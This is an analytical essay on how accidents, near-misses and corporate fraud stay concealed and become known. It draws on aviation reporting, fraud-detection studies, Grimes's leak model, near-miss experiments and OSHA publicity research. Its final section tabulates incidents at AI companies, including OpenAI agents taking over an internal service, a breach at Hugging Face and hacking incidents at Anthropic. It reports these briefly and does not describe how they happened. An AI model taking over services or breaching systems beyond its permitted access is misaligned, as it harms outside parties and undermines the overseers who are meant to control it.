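The two flights were alike in almost every important respect except the weather. According to *Early Warning*, a history of confidential reporting, the United crew could see the mountain and correct their mistake, but the TWA crew could not.

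There were other missed warnings besides United's silence. The FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other about approach clearances, and the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing cause. Both the US Air Force and TWA had told the FAA that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend freely. TWA's pilots lacked a warning about this particular hill, but the airline already knew about the general danger. The FAA dealt with the problem only after a public, fatal crash, which is evidence against relying on private warnings to a regulator.

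After the crash the FAA made two changes that could protect crews even if they had never heard of the United flight. It required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground, and it told controllers to include altitude limits in clearances like the one given to TWA 514.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The NTSB also recommended a national system for reporting incidents. The FAA started one in April 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), but soon asked the space agency NASA to take over. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone. It opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976, with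 funding from the FAA.

The system handles a report in four steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation sends NASA an account of an unsafe event or condition. Reporting is voluntary.
2. A specialist analyses the account and removes anything that could identify the person who sent it.
3. If the report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to correct it.
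4. NASA publishes selected reports, without names, in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter called *CALLBACK*.

The FAA cannot use a person's report to NASA to discipline them, though GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026), from a US committee on the safety of private flying, notes exceptions. FAA rules exclude accidents and criminal offences from this protection. The FAA may still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it normally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional, the person has no recent violations and they reported it to NASA within ten days.

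| | First quarter of operation, 1976 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,464 | 8,846 |
| Alerts issued | 130 | 36 |
| Reports per alert | About 11 | About 246 |

The 1976 figures come from *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the programme. Reports averaged 11,000 a month in 2025, according to AIN's *ACSF ASAP reports dip altitude deviation still tops* (2025), and the total since 1976 exceeds 2.3 million. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the reports in February 2026. A smaller share of reports now leads to an alert, perhaps because many describe known problems, though NASA may also have become more selective.

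NASA credits the system with considerable influence on a 1981 rule that bans distracting activity in the cockpit at critical moments, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. Reports are voluntary and unverified, so their number cannot be used to estimate how often a hazard occurs.

ASRS keeps the reporter's identity secret but makes the hazard public, so it doesn't fully support either side of the argument over confidentiality and publicity. It also lets any crew member report without a manager's permission. Workers at Shika could have used a similar channel to report despite the plant manager's decision to stay silent, if they had trusted it.

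### What the pairs can prove

| | Leningrad accident | RBMK rod effect | Fukushima Daiichi 3 | United near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 30 November 1975 | Late 1983 | 2 November 1978 | October 1974 |
| Inside knowledge | By May 1976 | By 23 December 1983 | Uncertain | October 1974 |
| Exposure | By 1991, Soviet commission | Autumn 1987 | 22 March 2007 | During the TWA 514 inquiry |
| Concealment period | Up to about 15 years | About 3 years 9 months | Up to 28 years 4 months | At least six weeks |
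| First reform | 15-rod rule, an internal fix | By June 1986, after Chernobyl | 15 March 2007, warning to power companies after Shika | April 1975, FAA reporting programme |

In each of these cases, someone knew about the hazard before it recurred, so the operators cannot fairly call the later event unforeseeable. Still, sharing the knowledge might not have prevented it. The TWA captain saw the correct altitude on the chart and explained it away, and Chernobyl's operators broke a safety rule that they did know.

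The pairs also come from a biased sample, because investigators usually discover an earlier near-miss while looking into a later accident. Suppose that companies hid 1,000 near-misses and shared another 1,000, and that ten in each group happened again elsewhere. Investigators would find ten accidents that followed hidden near-misses, and each would look like proof that hiding the near-miss had caused the accident, although sharing had made no difference. The hidden near-misses that never happened again would stay hidden, and nobody would write about the shared ones that never happened again.

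Some accidents have followed public warnings. The second 737 MAX crash came four months after the FAA's emergency directive, although that directive did not mention MCAS. The IAEA concluded that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States. Other operators need to receive a warning and believe that it applies to them.

A fair test would start with a list of near-misses made before anyone knew which would recur, then compare how often the ones operators shared and the ones they kept to themselves happened again. ASRS has the longest list in aviation, but it contains only events that people chose to report, and it removes identifying details, which makes it hard to match a report with a later accident.

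## Statistics and models of how long secrets last

The known concealment periods in the cases so far run from about a year at Texas A&M to nearly 53 years at Goldsboro. Their average would not show how long organisations usually keep an accident secret, because the cases include only secrets that were exposed. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2023) that with corporate crime "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught".

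This selection effect is worst for recent events. If a company hid an accident in 2020, the case can be on record today only if the secret lasted six years or less. Very short secrets are missing too, because an organisation may discover and correct a problem before outsiders hear of it.

To get around this problem, economists have estimated how much corporate fraud stays hidden, and David Robert Grimes of the University of Oxford has modelled how quickly insiders leak secrets.

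### How long detected frauds had lasted

Statistics are better for fraud than for accidents, although they mostly describe detected cases. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own organisations in 143 countries and territories. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, according to Professional Security (2026). A third lasted less than six months and only 5% more than five years, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026).

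*Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) compares the year in which companies broke the rules with the year in which regulators announced it. Only 30% of the cases came out in the same year, and 2.2% took more than eight years. These percentages exclude frauds that regulators never found, so the share of all frauds that stay hidden for more than eight years could be higher.

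### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen revealed

To estimate the hidden share, researchers need a group of organisations that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen collapsed and its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and investors also examined these companies more closely.

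The estimate has four steps:

1. Assume that before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other large companies.
2. Assume that the new scrutiny exposed all the existing fraud at Andersen's former clients.
3. In each group, count the frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came out between then and the end of 2003.
4. Divide the rate at the other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

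Suppose the same fraction *f* of companies were committing fraud among Andersen's former clients and elsewhere, outsiders normally detect a fraction *d* of frauds, and all fraud at the former clients was exposed. The rate of exposed fraud is then *f* at the former clients and *f* × *d* at other companies. Dividing the second rate by the first gives *d* without needing to know *f*.

The researchers used four measures of misconduct. Their published totals and ratios imply the following counts:

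| Measure | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds exposed through auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

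Dyck and colleagues based their best estimate on the first two measures, because a new auditor is more likely to find false accounts than secret price-fixing. Together they give a detection rate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). About 3.4% of large companies a year were committing securities fraud that later came out, so the total, including undetected fraud, would be about 10% (3.4 ÷ 0.33).

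The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, but the error makes the estimate understate how much fraud goes undetected. If the new scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. Extra scrutiny of all companies after Enron would also make normal detection look better than it is.

An error in the first assumption could have the opposite effect. If Andersen was a lax auditor whose clients committed more fraud, the method would overstate how much fraud stays hidden elsewhere. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. But the measures covered only detected misconduct and warning signs in the accounts, so the comparison cannot rule out a difference in well-hidden fraud.

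The 33% also covers only about two years, so some of the remaining frauds may have come out later. The scrutiny of Andersen's clients may only have sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway. If so, those clients should have had fewer revelations than other companies in the following years, but the researchers found no significant difference for 2004 to 2006. This suggests that many of the extra frauds would otherwise have stayed hidden for longer.

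The measures also vary in seriousness. Nearly all the fraud cases were settled without a court finding, and a company may correct its accounts because a new auditor disagrees with an old judgement. "A third of frauds" is therefore shorthand for several kinds of alleged misconduct.

Other methods give very different answers. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) estimates that about 14% of the fraudulent firms in a sample of 550 had escaped detection, with a plausible range of 3% to 28%. But its model assumes that the recorded frauds are a random selection of all frauds, which is unlikely if some companies are better at hiding than others. By contrast, a 2018 model by Zakolyukina, which Dyck and colleagues cite, put the detection rate at 6%, but it covered manipulation of accounts in general, much of it milder than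 fraud.

Nobody has a comparable figure for accidents. In November 2006 the Japanese regulator ordered power companies to search their records, which increased scrutiny somewhat as Andersen's collapse had. But the order applied to all the power companies, so there was no group under normal scrutiny for comparison. Accidents may be easier to hide than fraud, since companies have to publish audited accounts every year and no outsider routinely checks for near-misses in the same way.

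### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who started the process that brought each fraud to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

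The companies themselves revealed 64 of the frauds (30%), mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees revealed the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
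| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

The short-sellers' share is the least certain. Only five short-sellers openly exposed a fraud, and the researchers credited the group with 17 more cases because unusually heavy bets against the company preceded the news. The employees' share may be too low, because employees may have secretly tipped off journalists or analysts. When the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger settlements and fines, the media's share rose to 23.5%, so journalists matter more in bigger cases.

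Dyck and colleagues found that 45% of the employees who exposed a fraud did not give their names. Of those who did, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties for speaking out.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. American law lets people who report fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and such cases are common in healthcare, where the government is a large customer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Legal protection alone had no visible effect. Employees exposed 18% of frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblowers more protection, and 13% afterwards. But the law changed much else at the same time, and the share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%.

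These figures cover only frauds that came out, so they cannot show how likely an employee who knows of a fraud is to report it.

### Grimes's model of leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate how likely a conspiracy is to be exposed. He wanted to show that claims such as a faked Moon landing would require more people to keep quiet than plausibly could.

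His model assumes that each of *N* insiders has the same small chance *p* of leaking in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to expose the secret. The calculation is short:

- The yearly rate of exposure is *r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance that at least one insider leaks in a year.
- The chance of exposure by year *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*).
- The median time to exposure, by which half of such secrets would have come out, is 0.693 ÷ *r*.

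To estimate *p*, Grimes ran the calculation backwards from three exposed secrets:

| Secret | People involved | Years to exposure | Yearly chance of a leak per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which denied penicillin to men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

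Grimes used the lowest value of *p* to favour the people keeping the secret. For 1,000 insiders, it gives a yearly exposure rate of about 0.0041 and a median time to exposure of 0.693 ÷ 0.0041, or about 170 years. The table below repeats the calculation for other numbers of insiders and for the highest value of *p*. The last column covers a single event that needs no new insiders, and uses his formula for mortality with insiders aged 40 on average.

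| Insiders | Median time, lowest *p* | Median time, highest *p* | Chance that any insider ever leaks, lowest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 1,700 years | 29 years | 1% |
| 1,000 | 170 years | 3.2 years | 13% |
| 10,000 | 17 years | 0.8 years | 73% |
| 100,000 | 2.1 years | 0.7 years | Over 99% |

A median of 1,700 years makes sense only if new people keep replacing the original secret-keepers. Some secrets need new people to maintain them. The Japanese company Olympus, for instance, hid a $730 million loss for 20 years through bad acquisitions and accounting tricks. A near-miss like Goldsboro takes much less work to hide, and at the lowest leak rate a group of 100 people would almost certainly die without revealing it.

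The last column depends on a correction. In the original paper, the probability that a secret had been exposed eventually fell as insiders died, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become hidden again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equations for groups that change in size, and the results for groups of constant size did not change.

### Weaknesses of the model

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets, all of which were exposed. If similar groups have kept other secrets, the true leak rate is lower. Grimes accepted that this might bias the result, but thought that overestimating how many people knew each secret more than made up for it. For example, he counted the National Security Agency's entire staff, although far fewer would have known about the surveillance programme. If 1,000 people knew, *p* would be 30 times higher. The two errors bias *p* in opposite directions,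 and nobody knows which is larger.

The model also treats everyone as equally likely to leak, whatever their job or motives, though the difference between healthcare and other industries suggests that incentives matter a great deal. A single leak is also not always enough to expose a secret. Ralph Lapp described the Goldsboro near-miss in print in 1962, but his readers could not confirm it for another half century.

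Grimes also makes a mathematical error by using the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the number of leaks per year. A chance cannot exceed 1, so the median can never fall below 0.69 years, or about eight months, however many people know. If insiders leak independently, a million of them would produce about four leaks a year even at the lowest value of *p*, and the median would be about two months. At that value, the error makes little difference for 10,000 or fewer insiders. At the highest value, 10,000 insiders would produce about 2.5 leaks a year, and the median would be about 0.3 years, not the 0.8 in the table.

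Grimes counted only leaks from insiders, which is a more serious omission for hidden accidents. His model leaves out victims, wreckage, outside scientists and records requests, although he noted that outsiders would make exposure more likely.

Of the five main cases, only Facebook's research came out through an insider's leak, after about two years. The model gives a median of two years if there are about 100,000 insiders at the lowest value of *p*, or about 1,700 at the highest. The smaller number is easier to believe. The danger of the SRAM-A missiles also reached the press through a leak, after about 15½ years, by which time some 5,000 people had seen the evidence. For that many insiders, the model gives a median between one and 34 years. It doesn't cover the ways the other cases came out.

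### Insiders and outside traces

Adding outsiders to the model is simple if they act independently of the insiders. Suppose that victims, records or outside experts expose an event at a yearly rate *s*. The total rate is then *r* + *s*, and the median time to exposure is 0.693 ÷ (*r* + *s*). With *s* at 0.05, an arbitrary figure, and the lowest value of *p*, the median changes as follows:

- For 100 insiders, it falls from about 1,700 years to 14.
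- For 10,000 insiders, it falls from 17 years to 8.

Evidence that outsiders can find therefore matters most when few people know the secret. The Texas A&M infection fits this pattern. Probably few people knew about it, but it came out within about a year because the university had documents and state law let outsiders request them. The Shika plant kept no records and nobody was hurt, so outsiders had almost nothing to find, and the secret lasted until the regulator made the company investigate.

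An event with very few insiders, no victims and no records could stay hidden for good. Near-misses are more likely than accidents to fit that description, so they are probably the most under-represented events in any list of known cases. Large organisations are less likely to keep a secret that thousands of their staff share, but they can limit how many of them understand it. Grimes thought that conspiracies probably last more because they have few members than because those members are unusually discreet. Boeing's experience with MCAS suggests that an organisation can limit understanding without planning to, since many employees each knew a part but few could have explained the whole danger to an outsider.

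## Experiments and field studies on near-misses and publicity

Insiders who know every detail of a near-miss may still do nothing about it, either because they are hiding it or because they honestly think nothing serious happened. Outsiders often can't tell which, so researchers have run experiments in which they control who hears about a near-miss. The effect of publicity is also hard to isolate at Shika and Sverdlovsk, because so much else was changing at the same time. An economist studied that effect using a US policy that publicised some safety violations but not others that were almost identical.

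### Near-misses that people mistake for successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a spacecraft project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. Only luck separated the near-miss from the failure, so participants were mostly judging the result rather than the decisions. If real organisations do the same, a manager who takes a bad risk and avoids failure has little reason to reconsider, and others have little reason to ask questions.

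In a second set of experiments, participants made risky choices themselves. Each day they decided what a simulated Mars rover should do, using estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. According to the online supplement to Dillon and Tinsley's paper, participants in one of these experiments all saw the same failure data, but only some read an extra paragraph about earlier near-misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often.

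Some reassurance after a lucky escape is reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a manoeuvre has either a 10% or a 50% chance of ending in disaster and considers the two equally likely. The overall risk is then 30%. If the manoeuvre goes well once, the lower figure becomes more likely, and the overall risk falls to about 24%. But one escape should hardly change the estimate if the engineer already has good data on the risk, and it should raise the estimate if it shows that several safeguards failed.

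Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near-miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They suggested that the feeling of risk comes from associations, while the estimate comes from applying rules. If so, repeating the official probability to people who have had a near-miss may not make them more careful.

The effect of a near-miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the danger next time and take more risk. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. In an article on PreventionWeb, the researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near-misses. They give the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because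 of where some trees happen to stand. The owner could conclude that the house is safe there, or that it would have been destroyed if the trees had grown somewhere else. The engineers at Goldsboro disagreed in a similar way about whether design or luck had prevented an explosion.

Near-misses seem to reassure people more often than they alarm them. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from an association of workplace health specialists, calls the research "unequivocal" that reassurance is much more likely. It adds that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near-misses as warnings. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, applied the idea to households, which may prepare less for a hurricane after hearing that earlier ones did little damage. Much of this evidence comes from the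 same small group of researchers, so independent replications would strengthen it.

These findings suggest that an organisation can leave a danger unfixed and a near-miss hidden without anyone deciding to conceal it. Managers may think the near-miss showed that the safeguards worked, and may also see nothing worth reporting. Tinsley later wrote that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame when organisations fail to learn, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute.

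Disclosure could help in such a case by bringing in people who interpret the event differently, but outsiders are prone to the same mistake. If a company announces that a safeguard worked and nobody was hurt, the public may end up less worried than before, even if the announcement is accurate. Readers would learn more from a list of the safeguards that failed.

### Which near-misses airlines learned from

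Experiments on individuals cannot show how whole companies behave. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US commercial airlines. These airlines had cut the risk of death to 0.003 per 100 million passengers, which left so few accidents to learn from that further progress might depend on near-misses.

The airlines improved their safety after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). They improved after near-misses only when the danger was obvious. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) gives fire on board and ice on the wings as examples of near-misses that airlines learned from. Both had caused accidents in the past. Airlines paid less attention to an aircraft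 rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. The Enterprise's *BYU study* lists other near-misses that airlines treated as harmless:

- A member of the flight crew becoming incapacitated.
- Software or mechanical faults in cockpit displays.
- Poor handling of the aircraft as it slowed down after landing.
- Congestion on the taxiways.
- False alarms and nuisance warnings.

Madsen was concerned that airlines were looking for the causes of past accidents and could miss the causes of future ones. A new hazard has not yet caused any accidents. The Lion Air crew's narrow escape on the day before the first 737 MAX crash fits this concern, although the captain's incomplete maintenance entry is a simpler explanation for why nobody grounded the aircraft.

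The airlines may have been right to ignore some of these events. According to Georgetown's McDonough School of Business, the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition covers any occurrence short of an accident that affected or could have affected safety. Many events that meet this definition pose little danger, and no airline can thoroughly investigate every false alarm. The study was also observational, so some of the improvement after accidents may have come from regulators and manufacturers.

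Still, Madsen thought airlines paid more attention to near-misses than any other industry did. Airlines could also learn about other crews' mistakes through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. If even they learned only from near-misses that looked dangerous, industries without such a system probably learn less. The researchers advised airlines to collect reports on more kinds of near-miss and to watch for irregularities that have become so common that staff no longer notice them.

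### A US test of publicity

In May 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began a policy that called for a press release when an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the threshold to measure how publicity affects other employers.

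A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but it was more likely to appear in the newspaper. Comparing what happened around the two therefore separates the effect of publicity from that of the violations. The comparison would fail if employers or inspectors had manipulated fines to fall on one side of the threshold, but OSHA did not announce the threshold publicly, and Johnson found no unusual cluster of fines just above or below it.

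The detailed calculation appears in an earlier draft, Johnson (2017). It concerns facilities in the same sector within 5 km of the one that OSHA had fined:

1. Facilities near an employer fined just above the threshold had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections than those near an employer fined just below it.
2. OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points.
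3. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release.
4. Facilities in the comparison group averaged 2.36 violations, so a press release reduced violations by about 73%.

OSHA can count violations only where it inspects, and publicity might have changed which workplaces it visited. Johnson therefore repeated the first step using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and the results were similar. The improvement lasted for at least three years, the longest period he examined. It weakened with distance but remained detectable up to 50 km away. Facilities in other sectors did not improve, even nearby.

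Workers also seem to have been safer. Over three years, areas around employers fined above the threshold had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or by an accident that hospitalized at least three workers. This estimate is less certain than the one for violations because such accidents are rare.

The best-known result is that one OSHA press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections of similar facilities within 50 km, and violations there fell by about 30%. An earlier study had found that inspecting a facility reduced its later violations by 48%. These rounded figures give 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about 194 inspections, close to the published 210.

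The result depends on the area covered. The 2017 draft counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 km and arrived at "at least 40". The earlier study's estimates of the effect of an inspection ranged from 28% to 48%, and using the lower figure would raise 194 to about 333. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any effect of inspections on neighbouring employers.

One estimate in the online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* is that a fine above the threshold led to 0.43 fewer violations (standard error 0.25). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.92 fewer violations to 0.06 more, so that estimate alone does not rule out there being no effect. The results are good evidence that publicity improved safety, but the figure of 210 is much less certain than it looks.

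Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect workplace safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. Johnson's comparison largely addresses this objection, because other influences should be about the same on both sides of the threshold. Foulke also said that an employer with many small violations could avoid publicity, which is a fair criticism of the policy. According to Safety+Health, the Trump administration discontinued the policy.

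### Why employers responded to the press releases

Employers might have improved because they feared reputational damage, or because the press releases reminded them that OSHA could fine them too. Johnson tested one version of the second explanation, that managers were learning which rules OSHA was enforcing. If so, they should mainly have fixed the violations that the press release described, but other violations fell at least as much.

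In areas where unions were relatively common, a press release led to 3.9 fewer violations at nearby facilities, but where they were less common it had no detectable effect. Johnson argues that workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, so employers improve in advance to avoid those demands. Strongly unionised areas may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one around the threshold. In slides from 2022, Johnson also reported larger effects in areas with robust local newspapers.

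Customers can apply pressure too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks ended its relationship with a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. David Michaels, who ran OSHA from 2009 to 2017, told Safety+Health that DuPont's chief executive came to see him in 2015 after a press release about the deaths of four workers at a Texas plant. These anecdotes show that large companies noticed the publicity, but they don't show that the companies became safer.

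The study bears on the claim that telling a regulator in confidence can replace publicity. OSHA knew about the violations on both sides of the threshold and had imposed similar fines, but neighbouring employers improved more where it also issued a press release. Even the fines below the threshold were public, because OSHA's inspection records were available online. The press releases added attention, so publishing a record that few people read may achieve little.

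### How secret settlements affect product safety

The employers in Johnson's study could not stop OSHA from publicising their violations, but a company that injures its customers can often keep the matter quiet by settling their claims on condition that they do not talk. After a crash in September 2013 involving a Takata airbag, one claimant reached a confidential agreement with Chrysler within ten months, without filing a lawsuit. His lawyer suspected that the company was trying to buy silence, according to Carrier Management (2014). A company spokesman said that such settlements avoid legal costs and that confidentiality protects the parties' privacy.

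Daughety and Reinganum's *Secrecy and Safety* (2005) uses a mathematical model to examine how secret settlements affect safety. In the model, a firm sells a product without knowing how dangerous it is, then finds out from the complaints. It can keep selling the product or pay for a replacement, whose safety it can't know in advance. Customers can learn how many people were hurt if the firm settles openly, but if it settles secretly, they can only guess from the price and the firm's decision to keep the product.

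Secrecy also weakens victims' claims, because they can't share evidence. In the model, fewer of them can then prove that the product hurt them, so fewer claims lead to a settlement. The average cost of an injury to the customer and the firm together is:

*L* = harm to the victim + (share of victims with a provable claim × both sides' cost of settling)

The firm counts its customers' losses as well as its own, because customers pay less for a product they expect to hurt them. It replaces the product if the share of customers injured exceeds the average for a new product by more than *t* ÷ (*N* × *L*), where *t* is the cost of replacement and *N* is the number of customers.

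Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers, a replacement costs $1.5 million, and the average product injures 10% of its users. Each injury does $10,000 of harm, and settling a claim costs the two sides $5,000 in total. If all victims can prove their claims when settlements are open, but only half can when they are secret, the results are:

| | Open settlements | Secret settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of an injury, *L* | $15,000 | $12,500 |
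| Excess injuries the firm tolerates, *t* ÷ (*N* × *L*) | 10 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Firm replaces a product that injures more than | 20% of customers | 22% of customers |

A product that injures 21% of its users would therefore go off the market under open settlements and stay on it under secret ones.

Secrecy lowers safety in a second way, even if it does not weaken anyone's claim. A firm with a safer product charges more, but customers cannot check whether the higher price is justified, so some refuse to buy, and the safest products lose the most sales.

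### When secrecy can help

Replacing more products does not always benefit customers. In the example, victims' injuries are equally severe under both systems, and *L* falls only because the two sides spend less on settlements. If the product harms only its buyers, the firm in the model makes the right decision about replacement under either system, given these costs. Secrecy can then leave the firm better off without making customers worse off, because the savings on settlements and replacements outweigh the lost sales.

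This result depends on the strong assumptions that customers know the firm settles secretly and that they allow for it when they buy. Daughety and Reinganum thought that most consumers were only beginning to learn how common such settlements were. Customers who suspect nothing have no reason to be cautious or to pay less, so the firm escapes the main penalty for secrecy.

The case for secrecy is weaker when a product also harms bystanders. Their uncompensated losses do not affect its price, so the firm keeps dangerous products on the market too long with or without secrecy. DuPont's neighbours in West Virginia were bystanders, since they drank the contaminated water whether or not they bought Teflon. Bystanders can still benefit from secrecy, but only when it hardly weakens their claims and makes customers so wary that the firm sells less. The firm and its customers would then generally prefer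 openness.

Daughety and Reinganum calculated that a firm would gain by paying an independent auditor to show that it hides nothing if secrecy does little to weaken claims against it. If secrecy weakens claims a great deal, the firm may prefer secrecy even if the auditor is free. The firms with the most to gain from hiding evidence are therefore the least likely to volunteer for an audit.

Moss (2007), in *Illuminating Secrecy*, argued that a ban on confidential settlements would have too many competing effects to predict the net result. He concluded that economics gives no general reason to oppose a ban. Daughety and Reinganum did not recommend one either, partly because companies could instead keep secrets through private contracts, which courts supervise even less.

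### Armies, states and large companies

None of these studies covered an army or a secret state programme. The findings from the near-miss experiments probably apply most widely, because they concern how people judge risk and because NASA's employees and contractors judged the manager much as students did. The SRAM-A dispute also followed the pattern that AIHA describes, in which safety engineers were alarmed and senior officials were reassured.

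But the officials had other reasons to delay, including cost and military readiness, so the record cannot show how much psychology contributed. Large organisations, unlike students in a laboratory, can also employ specialists to challenge a reassuring interpretation. At Sandia, those specialists took years to persuade anyone with the power to act.

Johnson's results are harder to apply to large companies that hide their findings. Most of the inspections he studied were at construction sites and factories, where employers had similar competitors nearby, local newspapers and workers who might make demands. A large company faces similar pressures, but it can also afford lawyers and public relations staff to dispute the story, as Facebook did. OSHA's press releases described violations that inspectors had already documented, whereas a company may still dispute what a hidden finding means after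 a newspaper exposes it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had no customers or independent unions to put pressure on it, which may help explain why foreign accusations did not stop it. Publicity about a military programme is more likely to bring change where an elected body controls its funding, as Congress did when newspapers reported the danger of the SRAM-A missiles.

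## Incidents inside AI companies and how they became known

AI companies log much of what their models do in tests, so an incident usually leaves a record even if nobody notices it at the time, whereas the Shika plant kept no record of its chain reaction. But the logs belong to the companies, and in most of the cases below the public learned of the incident only after the company responsible came under pressure from a victim, a journalist or another company's disclosure.

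| Case | Event | Inside knowledge | Exposure | Concealment period | First change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test in India | 2022 | 2022 | June 2024, former employee and press | At least 17 months | None traceable to the exposure |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's staff messaging | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024, press | About 15 months | None traceable to the exposure |
| Account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker | June 2025, alarming finding | June 2025 | February 2026, press | About 8 months | February 2026, wider criteria for telling police |
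| OpenAI agents' takeover of an internal service | From 26 June 2026 | 5 July 2026 | August 2026, OpenAI | 1 to 2 months | 5 July 2026, internal fix |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July, victim; 21 July, OpenAI | 1 day | 19 July 2026, OpenAI begins stopping tests |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026, Anthropic | 6 days | 23 July 2026, hacking tests stopped |
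| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026, Anthropic | Under 6 weeks | Changes already under way |
| Meta's incident | By August 2026 | By 5 August 2026 | 5 August 2026, press | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's three incidents | May 2026 | End of July 2026 | 18 September 2026, press | About 7 weeks | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra's poor safety research | 2026 | 2026 | 4 November 2026, OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |

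These concealment periods exclude the time before a company noticed the incident. Anthropic did not notice its January incident for about seven months, and published it within weeks of finding it.

### Three cases that reached the public through the press

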